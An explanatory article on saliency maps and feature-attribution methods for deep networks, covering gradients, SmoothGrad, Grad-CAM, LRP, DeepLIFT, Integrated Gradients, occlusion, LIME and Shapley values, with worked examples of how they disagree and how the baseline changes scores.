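# Saliency maps and related attribution methods for deep networks: what they show, how they were tested, and why transformers allowed deeper study

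## What a saliency map is meant to show

A saliency map is a picture that scores each part of a neural network's input by how much it mattered to the network's output. The scores together are called an attribution. Each input feature, such as a pixel or a word, gets one number that represents its contribution to one output. Researchers usually display these numbers as a heat map laid over the input. They began computing such maps for individual decisions around 2010, when classifiers had become accurate but no one could tell what a given decision was based on. For much of the time since, they have disagreed about how far to trust the results.

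*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek, Wiegand and Müller, 2017) describes a typical case. A network correctly labels a photograph of a rooster partly hidden by yellow flowers. A heat map then marks the rooster's red comb and its wattle, the flap of skin under the beak. A person who sees the map will probably conclude that the network recognised the bird by its head and not by something in the background, and that may well be true. But by the paper's reasoning, another standard way of scoring the same photograph would have marked the flowers.

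### The network behind the map

An image classifier is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights, adds a constant to each result, and passes the results through a simple nonlinear function. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write most networks of this kind in one form, which for three layers is

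f(x) = W₃ φ(W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

Here x is the list of pixel values, the Ws are the weights, the bs are the added constants and φ is the nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights and constants until the outputs fit a large set of labelled examples. The usual choice for φ is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. While a ReLU outputs zero, small changes in its input have no effect on later layers, and this flatness causes several problems with saliency maps.

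The last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and the class with the highest logit becomes the label. A further step converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Attribution methods often use the logit rather than the probability, since the probability of "rooster" can rise merely because the logit for "hen" has fallen.

The gradient of a logit with respect to the input has one entry per pixel value. Each entry is the rate at which the logit would change if that value changed by a tiny amount and all the others stayed fixed. If the entry is 3, raising the value by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.03. Backpropagation, which training also uses to adjust the weights, gives every entry in one backward pass through the layers, so gradients take little compute. They describe only how the network responds to tiny changes to one image, and its response to a slightly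 larger change may be quite different.

Much of the research on image saliency used convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. The same weights can therefore detect an edge wherever it occurs, and later layers combine the results into larger patterns. A transformer, the design behind current language models, takes its input as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. It keeps a list of numbers for each token and updates these lists layer by layer. Within a layer, a component called attention copies information from some token positions to others, in proportions that the network computes for each input.

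### Sensitivity, contribution and computation

People take a heat map to answer at least three questions, and the answers can differ for the same image.

One of these questions is about sensitivity, meaning which pixels would change the score if someone altered them slightly. The gradient answers this directly. A sensitivity map should mark the flowers, even though yellow flowers are no sign of a rooster, because altering their pixels in the right way would restore the hidden part of the rooster and most likely raise the score. Samek and his co-authors argue this but don't present a measurement of it. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) make the same distinction for a car detector in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*. They write that sensitivity analysis addresses what makes an image "more/less a car", when the more basic question is what makes it a car at all.

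That more basic question is about contribution: which pixels account for the score, compared with the score the network gives to some reference input? The reference is called the baseline, and it stands for the absence of the features. For images it is often a completely black picture. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, defend the need for one by pointing to how people assign blame, which is by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the suspected cause. They also give a very small network for which sensitivity and contribution come apart, with one input and one ReLU:

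f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

One example is a network with a single input, x, whose output rises from 0 at the baseline x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though the input caused the whole rise in the output. Reading the gradient as the input's contribution would therefore lead to the false conclusion that the input had no effect on the output.

The two questions can also produce opposite rankings in a model with no flat regions. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a linear model that predicts a saver's capital after ten years from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The sensitivities are 1.05 and 10, so the second investment ranks first. But if the saver puts 1,000 into the first and 10 into the second, the first contributes 1,050 and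 the second 100, measured against a baseline of nothing invested. Both rankings are correct. A saver deciding where to invest more needs the sensitivities, and one who wants to know where the money came from needs the contributions. The contributions also depend on the baseline, which is obvious in a linear model but hidden in a heat map over a photograph. If the baseline is a saver who already had 900 in the first investment, that investment's contribution drops to 105, barely more than the second's.

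The map leaves open what the network did with the pixels. A bright patch on the comb could come from a network that responds to the colour red, one that responds to a jagged outline, or one that needs comb and beak together before the score changes. Some properties are also hard to show on a map. In the user study *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), participants who saw saliency maps were more likely to mention parts such as legs and tails as important to the classifier, while those without maps more often mentioned background and colour. The study's explanation is that general properties of an image belong to no individual pixel, so a map rarely highlights them directly.

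Critics sometimes call saliency maps shallow, which here means that they describe the link between one input and one output and leave out the computation in between. Montavon and his co-authors accepted this limit and said they wanted a "functional understanding" of a network's behaviour rather than a mechanistic or algorithmic one. Sundararajan and his co-authors required that two networks with equal outputs for every input receive identical attributions, however different their internal workings. A method that meets this requirement therefore cannot show which of two internal routes a network takes. Other methods pass scores back through every layer and so depend on the internals, but they too end with one number per pixel.

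A shallow description of a model can still be useful. Samek and his co-authors recount the case of a pneumonia model that rated asthmatic patients with heart problems as being at lower risk than healthy people, because such patients in the training data had been under strict medical supervision. A doctor who learned only that asthma lowered the risk score would see that something was wrong, without knowing how the model worked internally.

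### Where the maps came from

Methods for ranking features across a whole dataset are older than saliency maps. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009; journal version 2010), Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues sought to explain each prediction separately, using the gradient of the class probability at that data point. Their main test came from drug discovery. They trained a classifier (a Gaussian process, not a neural network) to predict from counts of 142 molecular substructures whether a compound causes mutations, and computed gradients for 4,512 test compounds. Chemists already knew that ten of those substructures cause mutations and five protect against them. When they ranked all 142 by average gradient, nine of the ten harmful substructures came near the top and the five protective ones came almost at the bottom, with a mean rank of 138.

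The individual gradients also showed an exception that an average would have hidden. Epoxides, one of the harmful groups, had gradients just below zero in almost all the steroids that contained them, and chemists had reported in 1983 that steroids are immune to the harmful effect of this group. This is about as good a result as a gradient explanation can give, partly because each feature was a count of something a chemist could name, whereas a single pixel means nothing on its own. Baehrens and colleagues also acknowledged that the gradient is zero at the centre of a cluster of data, where the class probability peaks, so it explains nothing there.

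Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to deep image classifiers, crediting the earlier work. They took a convolutional network trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes and mapped the size of the gradient of a class's logit at each pixel. They reasoned that the pixels with large values are those that need to change least to affect the score most, and that such pixels can be expected to lie on the object. They tested this in a 2013 object localisation competition, using the maps as the starting point for a colour-based segmentation of the image. Their error rate was 46.4 percent. The winner, which unlike their method was trained on object locations, had an error rate of 29.9 percent, but their own fully supervised entry from the year before had a higher error rate, 50.0 percent, on the same data. The large gradients therefore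 did tend to fall on the object, but a localisation test cannot show whether the network based its decision on those pixels.

The raw maps were also hard to read. According to *SmoothGrad* (2017), they are visually noisy and agree only roughly with the regions a person would pick out as meaningful. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still defines the saliency map by the same gradient, and describes a pixel with a large value as one the network is "looking at". That wording suggests the pixel is evidence for the network's answer, but the gradient measures only how sensitive the output is to that pixel. By the textbook's description, the network would also be "looking at" the flowers in front of the rooster.

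Talk of looking better fits an older use of the term "saliency map". In vision science, it means a map of how conspicuous each location in the visual field is, a definition that *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images* (2021) traces to work by Itti and colleagues in 1998. Such maps help predict where people look. Deep networks now make these predictions too, and *What Catches the Eye?* (2018) studies what those networks have learned. "Saliency model" can therefore mean either a predictor of human gaze or an attribution method for a classifier, depending on the literature. The two kinds of map look alike, but gaze predictions can be checked against eye-tracker recordings, whereas no instrument records which pixels mattered to a classifier.

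### Faithfulness, plausibility and the missing answer key

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model computes, and plausible to the extent that it convinces a person, whether or not it is faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that researchers often conflate the two and that this is dangerous. Its example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation the judge believes is accurate. In that case, a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome.

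How convincing a saliency map looks is a poor guide to whether it explains what the classifier did. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines shapes, over photographs and got images strikingly similar to those of some saliency methods. The edge detector uses no classifier or training data, so its outlines cannot explain anything a classifier did, even though an outline of a bird looks like a sensible reason for the label "bird".

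Usefulness is not a reliable sign that an explanation is accurate either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who use it would make better decisions because the better-looking explanations accompany the correct answers, even though none of the highlights would accurately show what the model relied on.

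Saliency maps are hard to check because normally nobody has the correct map to compare them with. People who understood the model well enough to supply one would not need the explanation. They can draw a box around the object, but the box shows what the network should use, which may not be what it does use. Sundararajan and his co-authors saw this problem in a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, where their method gave credit to pixels on a leaf as well as to the insect. The method may have erred, or the network may have learned that leaves go with butterflies. In the second case the map was right, and a score based on the box would have wrongly penalised it. They concluded that no empirical test they could think of would distinguish a fault in the method from a fault in the model.

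Even complete knowledge of the model would not always determine which scores are correct. A common requirement, called completeness, is that the scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline. For a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, this gives one equation with 10,000 unknown scores, and Wang and colleagues note that such a system has infinitely many solutions. Sundararajan and his co-authors illustrate the problem with a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. If the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3), the output rises from 0 to 1. Their method gives all the credit to the first number, which sets the minimum. A rival method from economics changes the numbers from their baseline values to their input values one at a time, in both possible orders, and averages the results. It gives each number half the credit, because the output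 stays at 0 until both have changed. Both answers satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and his co-authors admit that preferring one is "somewhat subjective".

That example is a problem because neither number has any effect without the other. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, heat maps rest on the assumption that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. In deep networks, the contributions routinely depend on each other. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore expect every attribution method to fail on some inputs, and they recommend asking how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input instead of whether it is faithful at all. Researchers still have to measure faithfulness without a known correct explanation to compare against, so they have relied on indirect tests. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language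 Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results from one task or model to the next.

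## How the maps are computed

Attribution methods use a forward pass, which computes the network's output from an input. Some also use a backward pass, which carries numbers from the output back to the input, as in computing a gradient. Some of these methods use the gradient unchanged, and others modify the backward pass. Methods that don't use gradients compare the outputs for altered inputs.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give a definition that fits most of them. The scores φ₁ to φ_d of the d input features depend on the model f, the input x and a baseline x′. Here f usually stands for the logit of one class. The attribution is additive if

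φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′)

which is the completeness property. Sarpong and Commey argue that no such method is free of assumptions. Whoever computes a map has to settle what to compare the input with and what it means for a feature to be absent, and different choices can lead to different scores without any error in the calculation.

### The gradient and two repairs

Simonyan and colleagues justified the plain gradient by analogy with a linear model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d + b, where the size of each weight shows how strongly its pixel affects the score. A deep network isn't linear, but very close to one particular image a linear function approximates it well, and the weights of that function are the entries of the gradient. The score of pixel i is therefore

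φᵢ = |∂f/∂xᵢ|

Each pixel in a colour photograph has red, green and blue values, so it has three gradients. Simonyan and his co-authors kept the largest of the three gradient magnitudes.

What people see in a heat map depends partly on how the scores are displayed. Taking the absolute value discards the difference between evidence for a class and evidence against it, and Ancona and colleagues left the method out of their comparison for this reason. But the sign is hard to interpret on photographs. *SmoothGrad* explains that a white ball on a dark background has a positive gradient and a dark ball on a bright background has a negative one, even though both images show a ball. The same paper recommends capping the scores at about the 99th percentile, because a few pixels have such large gradients that the rest of the map may otherwise look black.

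The gradient also takes no account of how large a feature's value is. Gradient times input adds this:

φᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

In a linear model, gradient times input is a feature's weight times its value, which is its contribution to the score. In a deep network, it estimates how much the output would fall if the feature were set to zero, assuming the gradient stays constant along the way. Zero is therefore an implicit baseline. The maps tend to look sharper than plain gradient maps, but some of the sharpness may come from the image itself, because an edge between black and white can produce an edge in the product even where the gradient has none. If black is encoded as zero, a black ball on a white background always gets an attribution of zero, however much the classifier relies on it.

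SmoothGrad addresses the visual noise in gradient maps. Its inventors followed the gradient at one pixel while they changed an image so slightly that a person could not see the difference and the network's label stayed correct. The gradient swung widely over that short distance. They concluded that its value at exactly one image is partly an accident, and that a local average would mean more. The method adds random noise to the image n times, computes a gradient map for each copy and averages them:

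φ(x) = (1/n) × Σ M(x + noise)

where M is the gradient map. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values worked best, and more than 50 copies made little visible difference. The inventors judged this by eye. They also conceded that the scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision, in which case smoothing would remove information that belongs in the map. A later criticism concerns the noise itself. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that some of the noisy copies contain pixel values outside the range that images can have, and puts the share of noise from this source as high as 12.6 percent.

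### Other rules at the ReLU

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) used a deconvolutional network, or DeconvNet, to show which pattern in an image had activated a given unit in the middle of a network. The DeconvNet sets every other activation in that unit's layer to zero and then runs the layers in reverse. Where the network has a pooling layer, which keeps only the largest value in each small region, the DeconvNet first puts each value back at the location that held the maximum. It then sets negative values to zero and applies the layer's filters in flipped form, repeating these steps down to the pixels.

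Simonyan and his co-authors showed that the DeconvNet's backward pass computes a gradient, except at the ReLUs. Let z be the input to a ReLU on the forward pass, and let R be the signal that reaches it from the layer above on the backward pass. The gradient computation passes R on if z is positive, whereas the DeconvNet passes R on if R is positive, regardless of z. Guided backpropagation, from *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), passes R on only if both z and R are positive.

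| z on the forward pass | R on the backward pass | Gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| −1 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Striving for Simplicity* adopted the stricter rule because its network had no pooling layers, so the DeconvNet had no recorded locations of maxima to use. Without them, it produced no recognisable structure for the higher layers, whereas guided backpropagation did. Guided backpropagation sets negative signals to zero, which removes every route through which a pixel would lower the chosen unit's activation and makes the pictures much cleaner.

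For the same reason, neither method can properly show evidence against a class. The SmoothGrad paper also compared methods on photographs that contained two objects, and guided backpropagation seemed the worst at producing different maps for the two classes. A map for "cat" that looks much like the map for "dog" can't explain why the network preferred one of them. Later proofs confirmed that some methods of this kind largely ignore the model.

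### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2016, avoids the lower layers altogether. It works on the last convolutional layer, where each channel is a small grid that records how strongly one learned pattern is present at each location. As Wang and colleagues set it out, the method has two steps:

wₖ = average over all locations of ∂f/∂Aₖ

map = ReLU(w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + w_KA_K)

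Here Aₖ is the grid of channel k. If a channel responds to red combs and a stronger response would raise the "rooster" logit, that channel gets a positive weight and its active locations add to the map. The final ReLU removes locations where the sum is negative. An earlier method, class activation mapping, used the same weighted sum but required the network to have a particular pooling layer. Taking the weights from gradients removed that requirement.

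The resolution of a Grad-CAM map is limited by the grid of the layer it is computed from. In the network of Zeiler and Fergus, an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a grid of 6 by 6, so each cell represents a square about 37 pixels wide. Users enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph, which produces a smooth blob rather than an outline. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the enlarged grid by a guided backpropagation map to recover detail. The combination looks sharper, but Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) note in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that it inherits guided backpropagation's inability to show negative evidence.

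### Saturation, LRP and DeepLIFT

None of these methods handles saturation. An output saturates when the features have already raised it as far as they can, so small changes to them no longer affect it. For example, the one-input network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is saturated at x = 2, where its gradient is zero. Multiplying the gradient by the input still gives zero.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, divides the output score among the units of the layer below, then divides each share again, and continues until the shares reach the pixels. The share of unit i is

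Rᵢ = Σⱼ [aᵢwᵢⱼ / (Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ + bⱼ)] × Rⱼ

where aᵢ is the activation of unit i, wᵢⱼ is its weight into unit j above, bⱼ is the added constant and Rⱼ is the share that unit j holds. If unit j holds a share of 8 and receives 3 from one unit and 1 from another, with no constant, they get 6 and 2. In practice people add a tiny number ε to the denominator to avoid dividing by almost zero, hence the name ε-LRP for this version.

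Although the ε-LRP formula contains no gradient, *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) proved that in a ReLU network it reduces to gradient times input, apart from the effect of ε. An active ReLU returns its input unchanged, so the denominator at one layer cancels the activation in the numerator at the next. This leaves the product of the weights along each route, which is the gradient, times the pixel's value. ε-LRP therefore has the saturation problem too. In the one-input network at x = 2, the output of 1 comes entirely from the added constant, so the input gets an attribution of zero. Sundararajan and colleagues counted LRP among the methods that avoid the problem, but that can't be true of this rule in ReLU networks.

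ε-LRP does differ from the gradient for other nonlinear functions, and it is sometimes worse. Ancona and his co-authors showed that it replaces the slope of each nonlinear function with the ratio of the function's output to its input. The sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, turns an input of 0.01 into about 0.5. The ratio there is about 50, while the slope is about 0.25. In their experiments with sigmoid networks, the scores were concentrated on a few features and meant little.

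DeepLIFT, from Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, deals with saturation by means of a baseline, which they call a reference. It runs the network on the input and on the reference and records the change in every unit between the two runs. The backward pass then uses ratios of changes where a gradient would use slopes:

m = Δy / Δx

where Δx is the change in what enters a nonlinear function and Δy is the change in what leaves it. This is the Rescale rule. For the linear part of a layer, m is simply the weight. The multipliers combine from layer to layer as gradients do, and a feature's score is its own change times the combined multiplier.

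In the one-input network with a reference of 0 and an input of 2, the value entering the ReLU goes from 1 to −1 and the value leaving it goes from 1 to 0, so the multiplier is 0.5. The weights on either side of the ReLU are both −1 and multiply to 1, so the input's attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full rise in the output.

DeepLIFT also avoids sudden jumps in the scores. If a unit subtracts 10 from its input before the ReLU, gradient times input gives that input a score of 0 when its value is just under 10 and about 10 when it is just over, although the output has barely moved from zero. DeepLIFT's score starts at zero at that point and rises with the output.

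In the 2016 paper, DeepLIFT's inventors tested an early version of the method on artificial DNA sequences 200 letters long. A network had to distinguish sequences containing both of two patterns, GATA and CAGATG, from sequences containing only one. In the one sequence shown, DeepLIFT marked both patterns, but gradient times input missed GATA. The inventors had planted the patterns, so they knew both mattered to the task. One sequence is weak evidence, but the failure is the kind that saturation would produce.

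The Rescale rule also has a weakness, which its inventors acknowledged. For a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, it gives all the credit to one of them. To address this, they added a second rule, RevealCancel, which handles the positive and negative parts of a change separately. According to *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023), RevealCancel measures the effect of the positive part before and after adding the negative part, then averages the two results. With the usual way of building the minimum from a ReLU, each number then gets half the credit.

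### Integrated Gradients and its axioms

Sundararajan and his co-authors approached saturation from the other direction. They kept the true gradient and changed where to measure it. Their method, Integrated Gradients, moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and averages the gradient along the way:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. With a black baseline, the intermediate images are the same photograph at increasing brightness. In practice, one computes the gradient for a series of these images, averages the gradients and multiplies the average by the difference between input and baseline. In the one-input network, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half, so the average is 0.5. The difference between input and baseline is 2, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

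For a linear model, the gradient is the same everywhere, so each feature's score is exactly (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × wᵢ, where xᵢ is the feature's value, xᵢ′ is its baseline value, and wᵢ is its weight.

Sundararajan and his co-authors defended the method with axioms, which are properties that a good attribution ought to have:

- Sensitivity(a): if the input differs from the baseline in one feature only, and the outputs differ, that feature gets a score other than zero.
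- Sensitivity(b), or dummy: a feature on which the function does not depend gets a score of zero.
- Completeness: the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′).
- Implementation invariance: two networks with equal outputs for every input get identical attributions.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, so are its attributions. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gives the example of several models that vote on an answer.
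- Symmetry preservation: if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores.

Completeness implies sensitivity(a), because when only one feature changes, its attribution must equal the whole change in output. The plain gradient violates sensitivity(a), as the one-input network shows, although Sarpong and Commey list raw saliency as satisfying it.

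DeepLIFT and LRP violate implementation invariance. Sundararajan and his co-authors demonstrated this with two small networks:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The functions f and g differ only in whether 1 is subtracted before or after the first ReLU, and they return the same output for every input. At (3, 1), both return 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives attributions of (1.5, −0.5) for both functions, while DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for f and (2, −1) for g. DeepLIFT's attributions differ because ratios of changes, unlike slopes, don't combine correctly from one layer to the next.

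Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose of the map. If the map is meant to show how the output depends on the input, two networks that compute the same function should give the same map. Someone studying what happened inside the network might welcome a method that responds to differences in implementation, although DeepLIFT's rules don't ensure that the resulting differences in scores are informative. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that SmoothGrad and SHAP, a later method based on game theory, also satisfy implementation invariance.

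The axioms rule out many methods but don't single out Integrated Gradients. It averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline to the input, but one can average the gradient along any other path between them. Sundararajan and his co-authors cite a 2004 theorem by Friedman, which states that such path methods are the only ones that always satisfy implementation invariance, sensitivity(b), linearity and completeness. They then prove that the straight line is the only single path that preserves symmetry. However, they acknowledge that an average over several paths can also satisfy all the axioms. The Shapley value is one such average, and it can give different answers from Integrated Gradients.

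Ancona and his co-authors found a very high correlation between DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients on most of their tasks, and recommended DeepLIFT as a faster approximation. The approximation failed in networks that multiply two internal signals together, as the gates of some recurrent networks do, and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule as they implemented it no longer satisfied completeness in those networks.

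### Removing parts of the input

The other family of methods needs no gradient. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered the face of a Pomeranian, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply, and the network's answer became "tennis ball", because there was a ball in the picture as well. This is occlusion, and the score of a feature is

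φᵢ = f(x) − f(x with feature i set to its baseline value)

A person can check an occlusion score directly by covering that part of the image and running the network again. The scores depend on the size of the square. When Ancona and his co-authors tried squares of several sizes, only the bigger ones produced maps that focused on the main subject. Occlusion also gives too low a score to features that can substitute for each other. If either of two wheels is enough for the label "car", covering only one changes nothing, so both get a score of zero.

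LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, removes several features at once. It divides an image into patches and creates many copies in which a random selection of patches is missing. A mask z records each selection, with zᵢ = 1 if patch i is present and 0 if it is absent. LIME then fits a linear model to the network's outputs by choosing the scores that make the following sum as small as possible:

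Σ π(z) × [f(z) − φ₀ − φ₁z₁ − … − φ_dz_d]²

Here f(z) is the network's output for the copy with mask z, and the weight π(z) is larger for copies that resemble the original. The full method also limits how many patches may get a score, to keep the explanation short. The method works for any model, including those without gradients, but Sundararajan and his co-authors objected that the altered copies are not guaranteed to leave the flat region around a saturated input. This is also why the definition of "resemble" matters, since it determines how much influence copies with many missing patches have.

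Shapley values come from a 1953 paper on how to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among the people who took part. This is the method from economics that gave two numbers half the credit each for their minimum. Each participant gets credit for the increase on arrival, averaged over every possible order of joining. For features, v(S) stands for the output when only the features in the set S are present, and the score is

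φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is what feature i adds to the set. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies completeness, symmetry, linearity and the dummy property for every such v.

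SHAP is the name that Lundberg and Lee gave in 2017 to a group of methods that compute or approximate these values for machine-learning models. One of them, KernelSHAP, minimises the same sum as LIME with a different weight:

π(z) = (d − 1) / [C(d, |z|) × |z| × (d − |z|)]

where |z| is the number of features present and C(d, |z|) is the number of masks with that many. The two masks with all features or none would get infinite weight, so the method fits them exactly. Masks with nearly all features or nearly none get the most weight among the rest. Lundberg and Lee proved that with this weight, and with every mask included, the fit returns the exact Shapley values. So in this respect LIME and SHAP differ less in procedure than in which altered copies count most.

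### Cost

The table lists the model runs that each method needs for one map.

| Method | Model runs for one map |
|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient times input, DeconvNet, guided backpropagation, LRP | One forward and one backward pass |
| Grad-CAM | One forward pass, and a backward pass down to the last convolutional layer |
| DeepLIFT | Two forward passes (input and reference) and one backward pass |
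| SmoothGrad | About 50 forward and 50 backward passes |
| Integrated Gradients | 20 to 300 forward and backward passes |
| Occlusion | One forward pass for the intact input and one per square or feature |
| LIME, KernelSHAP | One forward pass per sampled mask |
| Exact Shapley values | Up to 2ᵈ forward passes for d features |

The range of steps given for Integrated Gradients is the number Sundararajan and his co-authors needed to get within 5 percent of the exact integral, though they needed 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. Completeness provides a convenient check, since scores that don't add up to the difference in output mean there were too few steps.

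For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, covering each pixel in turn takes 10,001 forward passes. Calculating Shapley values exactly takes even more computation, because even 20 features have about a million possible subsets, and Sarpong and Commey regard exact calculation as generally infeasible with more features than that. One can sample random orders of the features instead, but each order takes about one run per feature, or about 10,000 runs for the same image. Methods that remove features therefore usually work with a few dozen patches instead of pixels, so the heat map depends on how the image is divided.

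### One prediction, four answers

A function with two inputs is enough to show how the methods disagree:

f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

Suppose a tank holds one litre. Ann pours in x₁ litres, Ben pours in x₂ litres, and anything above one litre runs off. The output is the amount left in the tank, and in the baseline neither pours anything. If Ann pours 1 litre and Ben pours 0.6, the output rises from 0 to 1, and the methods divide the credit as follows.

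| Method | Ann (x₁ = 1) | Ben (x₂ = 0.6) | The question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | What would one more drop from this person change? |
| Occlusion | 0.4 | 0 | How much less would there be without this person? |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.625 | 0.375 | Whose water is in the tank if both pour together and finish together? |
| Shapley values | 0.7 | 0.3 | How much does this person add on average, if they pour one after the other in random order? |

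The gradient is zero for both Ann and Ben because the tank is full. Occlusion assigns Ann 0.4 litres, because removing her leaves only Ben's 0.6, and assigns Ben nothing, because the tank stays full without him.

Integrated Gradients increases both amounts from zero in proportion. When Ann and Ben have each poured a fraction α of their amount, the total is 1.6α litres, which reaches one litre at α = 1/1.6 = 0.625. The gradient is 1 for both up to that point and 0 afterwards, so Ann's attribution is 1 × 0.625 = 0.625 and Ben's is 0.6 × 0.625 = 0.375.

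The Shapley calculation averages each person's contribution over the two orders in which Ann and Ben can pour. If Ann pours first, she fills the tank, so she adds 1 and Ben adds 0. If Ben pours first, he adds 0.6 and Ann adds the remaining 0.4. Ann's average is therefore 0.7 and Ben's is 0.3.

Only the last two methods give scores that add up to the whole litre. The gradient's scores add up to 0 and occlusion's to 0.4. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje used this same function, with both inputs at 1, to show how occlusion fails. Either person alone would then have filled the tank, so occlusion gives both of them zero.

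The other methods give scores similar to those of these four. Gradient times input and ε-LRP give (0, 0). SmoothGrad with noise of standard deviation 0.2 gives only about 0.02 for both scores, because fewer than 2 in 100 noisy copies land where the tank isn't full. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives (0.625, 0.375) if the function is written as 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂). LIME's scores depend on how the masks are weighted. If all four masks count equally, it gives (0.7, 0.3), the same as the Shapley calculation. As the weight of the mask that leaves out both Ann and Ben shrinks towards zero, the scores approach occlusion's (0.4, 0).

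Each of these answers is correct, and which one is useful depends on the question. Someone who wants to know which input to remove to change the decision needs occlusion, while someone who wants to divide the change in output among the inputs needs a method with completeness. Ancona and his co-authors found a similar difference using an image of a handwritten zero. They set pixels to zero in order of their scores. At first, removing the pixels that occlusion ranked highest changed the output more, but after about 20 pixels, the ranking from Integrated Gradients had the larger effect. They concluded that occlusion describes each pixel alone, while Integrated Gradients better captures the combined effect of many pixels. This result comes from one digit and one network, but it is consistent with the tank example.

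### Choosing the baseline

The baseline so far has been an empty tank. If Ann's litre was already in the tank when the measurement began, the baseline is (1, 0) instead. The input is still (1, 0.6) and the output is still 1. But the output is now also 1 at the baseline and along the whole line from there to the input, so Integrated Gradients gives (0, 0). Completeness still holds, because the scores sum to 0 and the outputs at the baseline and the input are equal. Changing only the baseline has reduced Ann's score from 0.625 to 0.

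Changing the baseline can also shift scores from one feature to another. Sarpong and Commey show this with the product f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1). From a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each feature 0.5. From (1, 0), it gives 0 to the first and 1 to the second, because only the second differs from the baseline.

The factor (xᵢ − xᵢ′) gives a score of exactly zero to any pixel whose value equals the baseline. With the usual black baseline, the blackest feathers of a crow would be blank on the map even if the network recognised the crow by them. With a white baseline, those feathers could get nonzero scores, but white pixels would get zero. A viewer who doesn't know the baseline can't tell whether a blank area had no effect on the network or just matched the baseline's colour.

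Sundararajan and his co-authors recommend a baseline with an output near zero, so that the scores divide up the output itself. They say the baseline should also contain no signal. One could alter a photograph of a microscope very slightly so that the network's score for "elephant" is zero, but a map computed from that baseline would include traces of the microscope. Black images and images of random noise both contain no signal. They prefer black partly because it may give cleaner pictures of edges, a reason that concerns the map's appearance rather than its accuracy. For text, they replace the numbers representing each word with zeros, which correspond to no real word.

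Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje suggest that DeepLIFT users choose a baseline by asking what they want to measure differences against. For handwritten digits they used zeros, the background colour. For DNA they used either the average frequency of each letter or shuffled versions of the same sequence, averaging the scores over several shuffles. Shuffling keeps the letters but destroys their order, so the comparison shows the effect of the patterns rather than the composition. Photographs have no equally convincing baseline, because it is much less clear what the same image "without content" would be.

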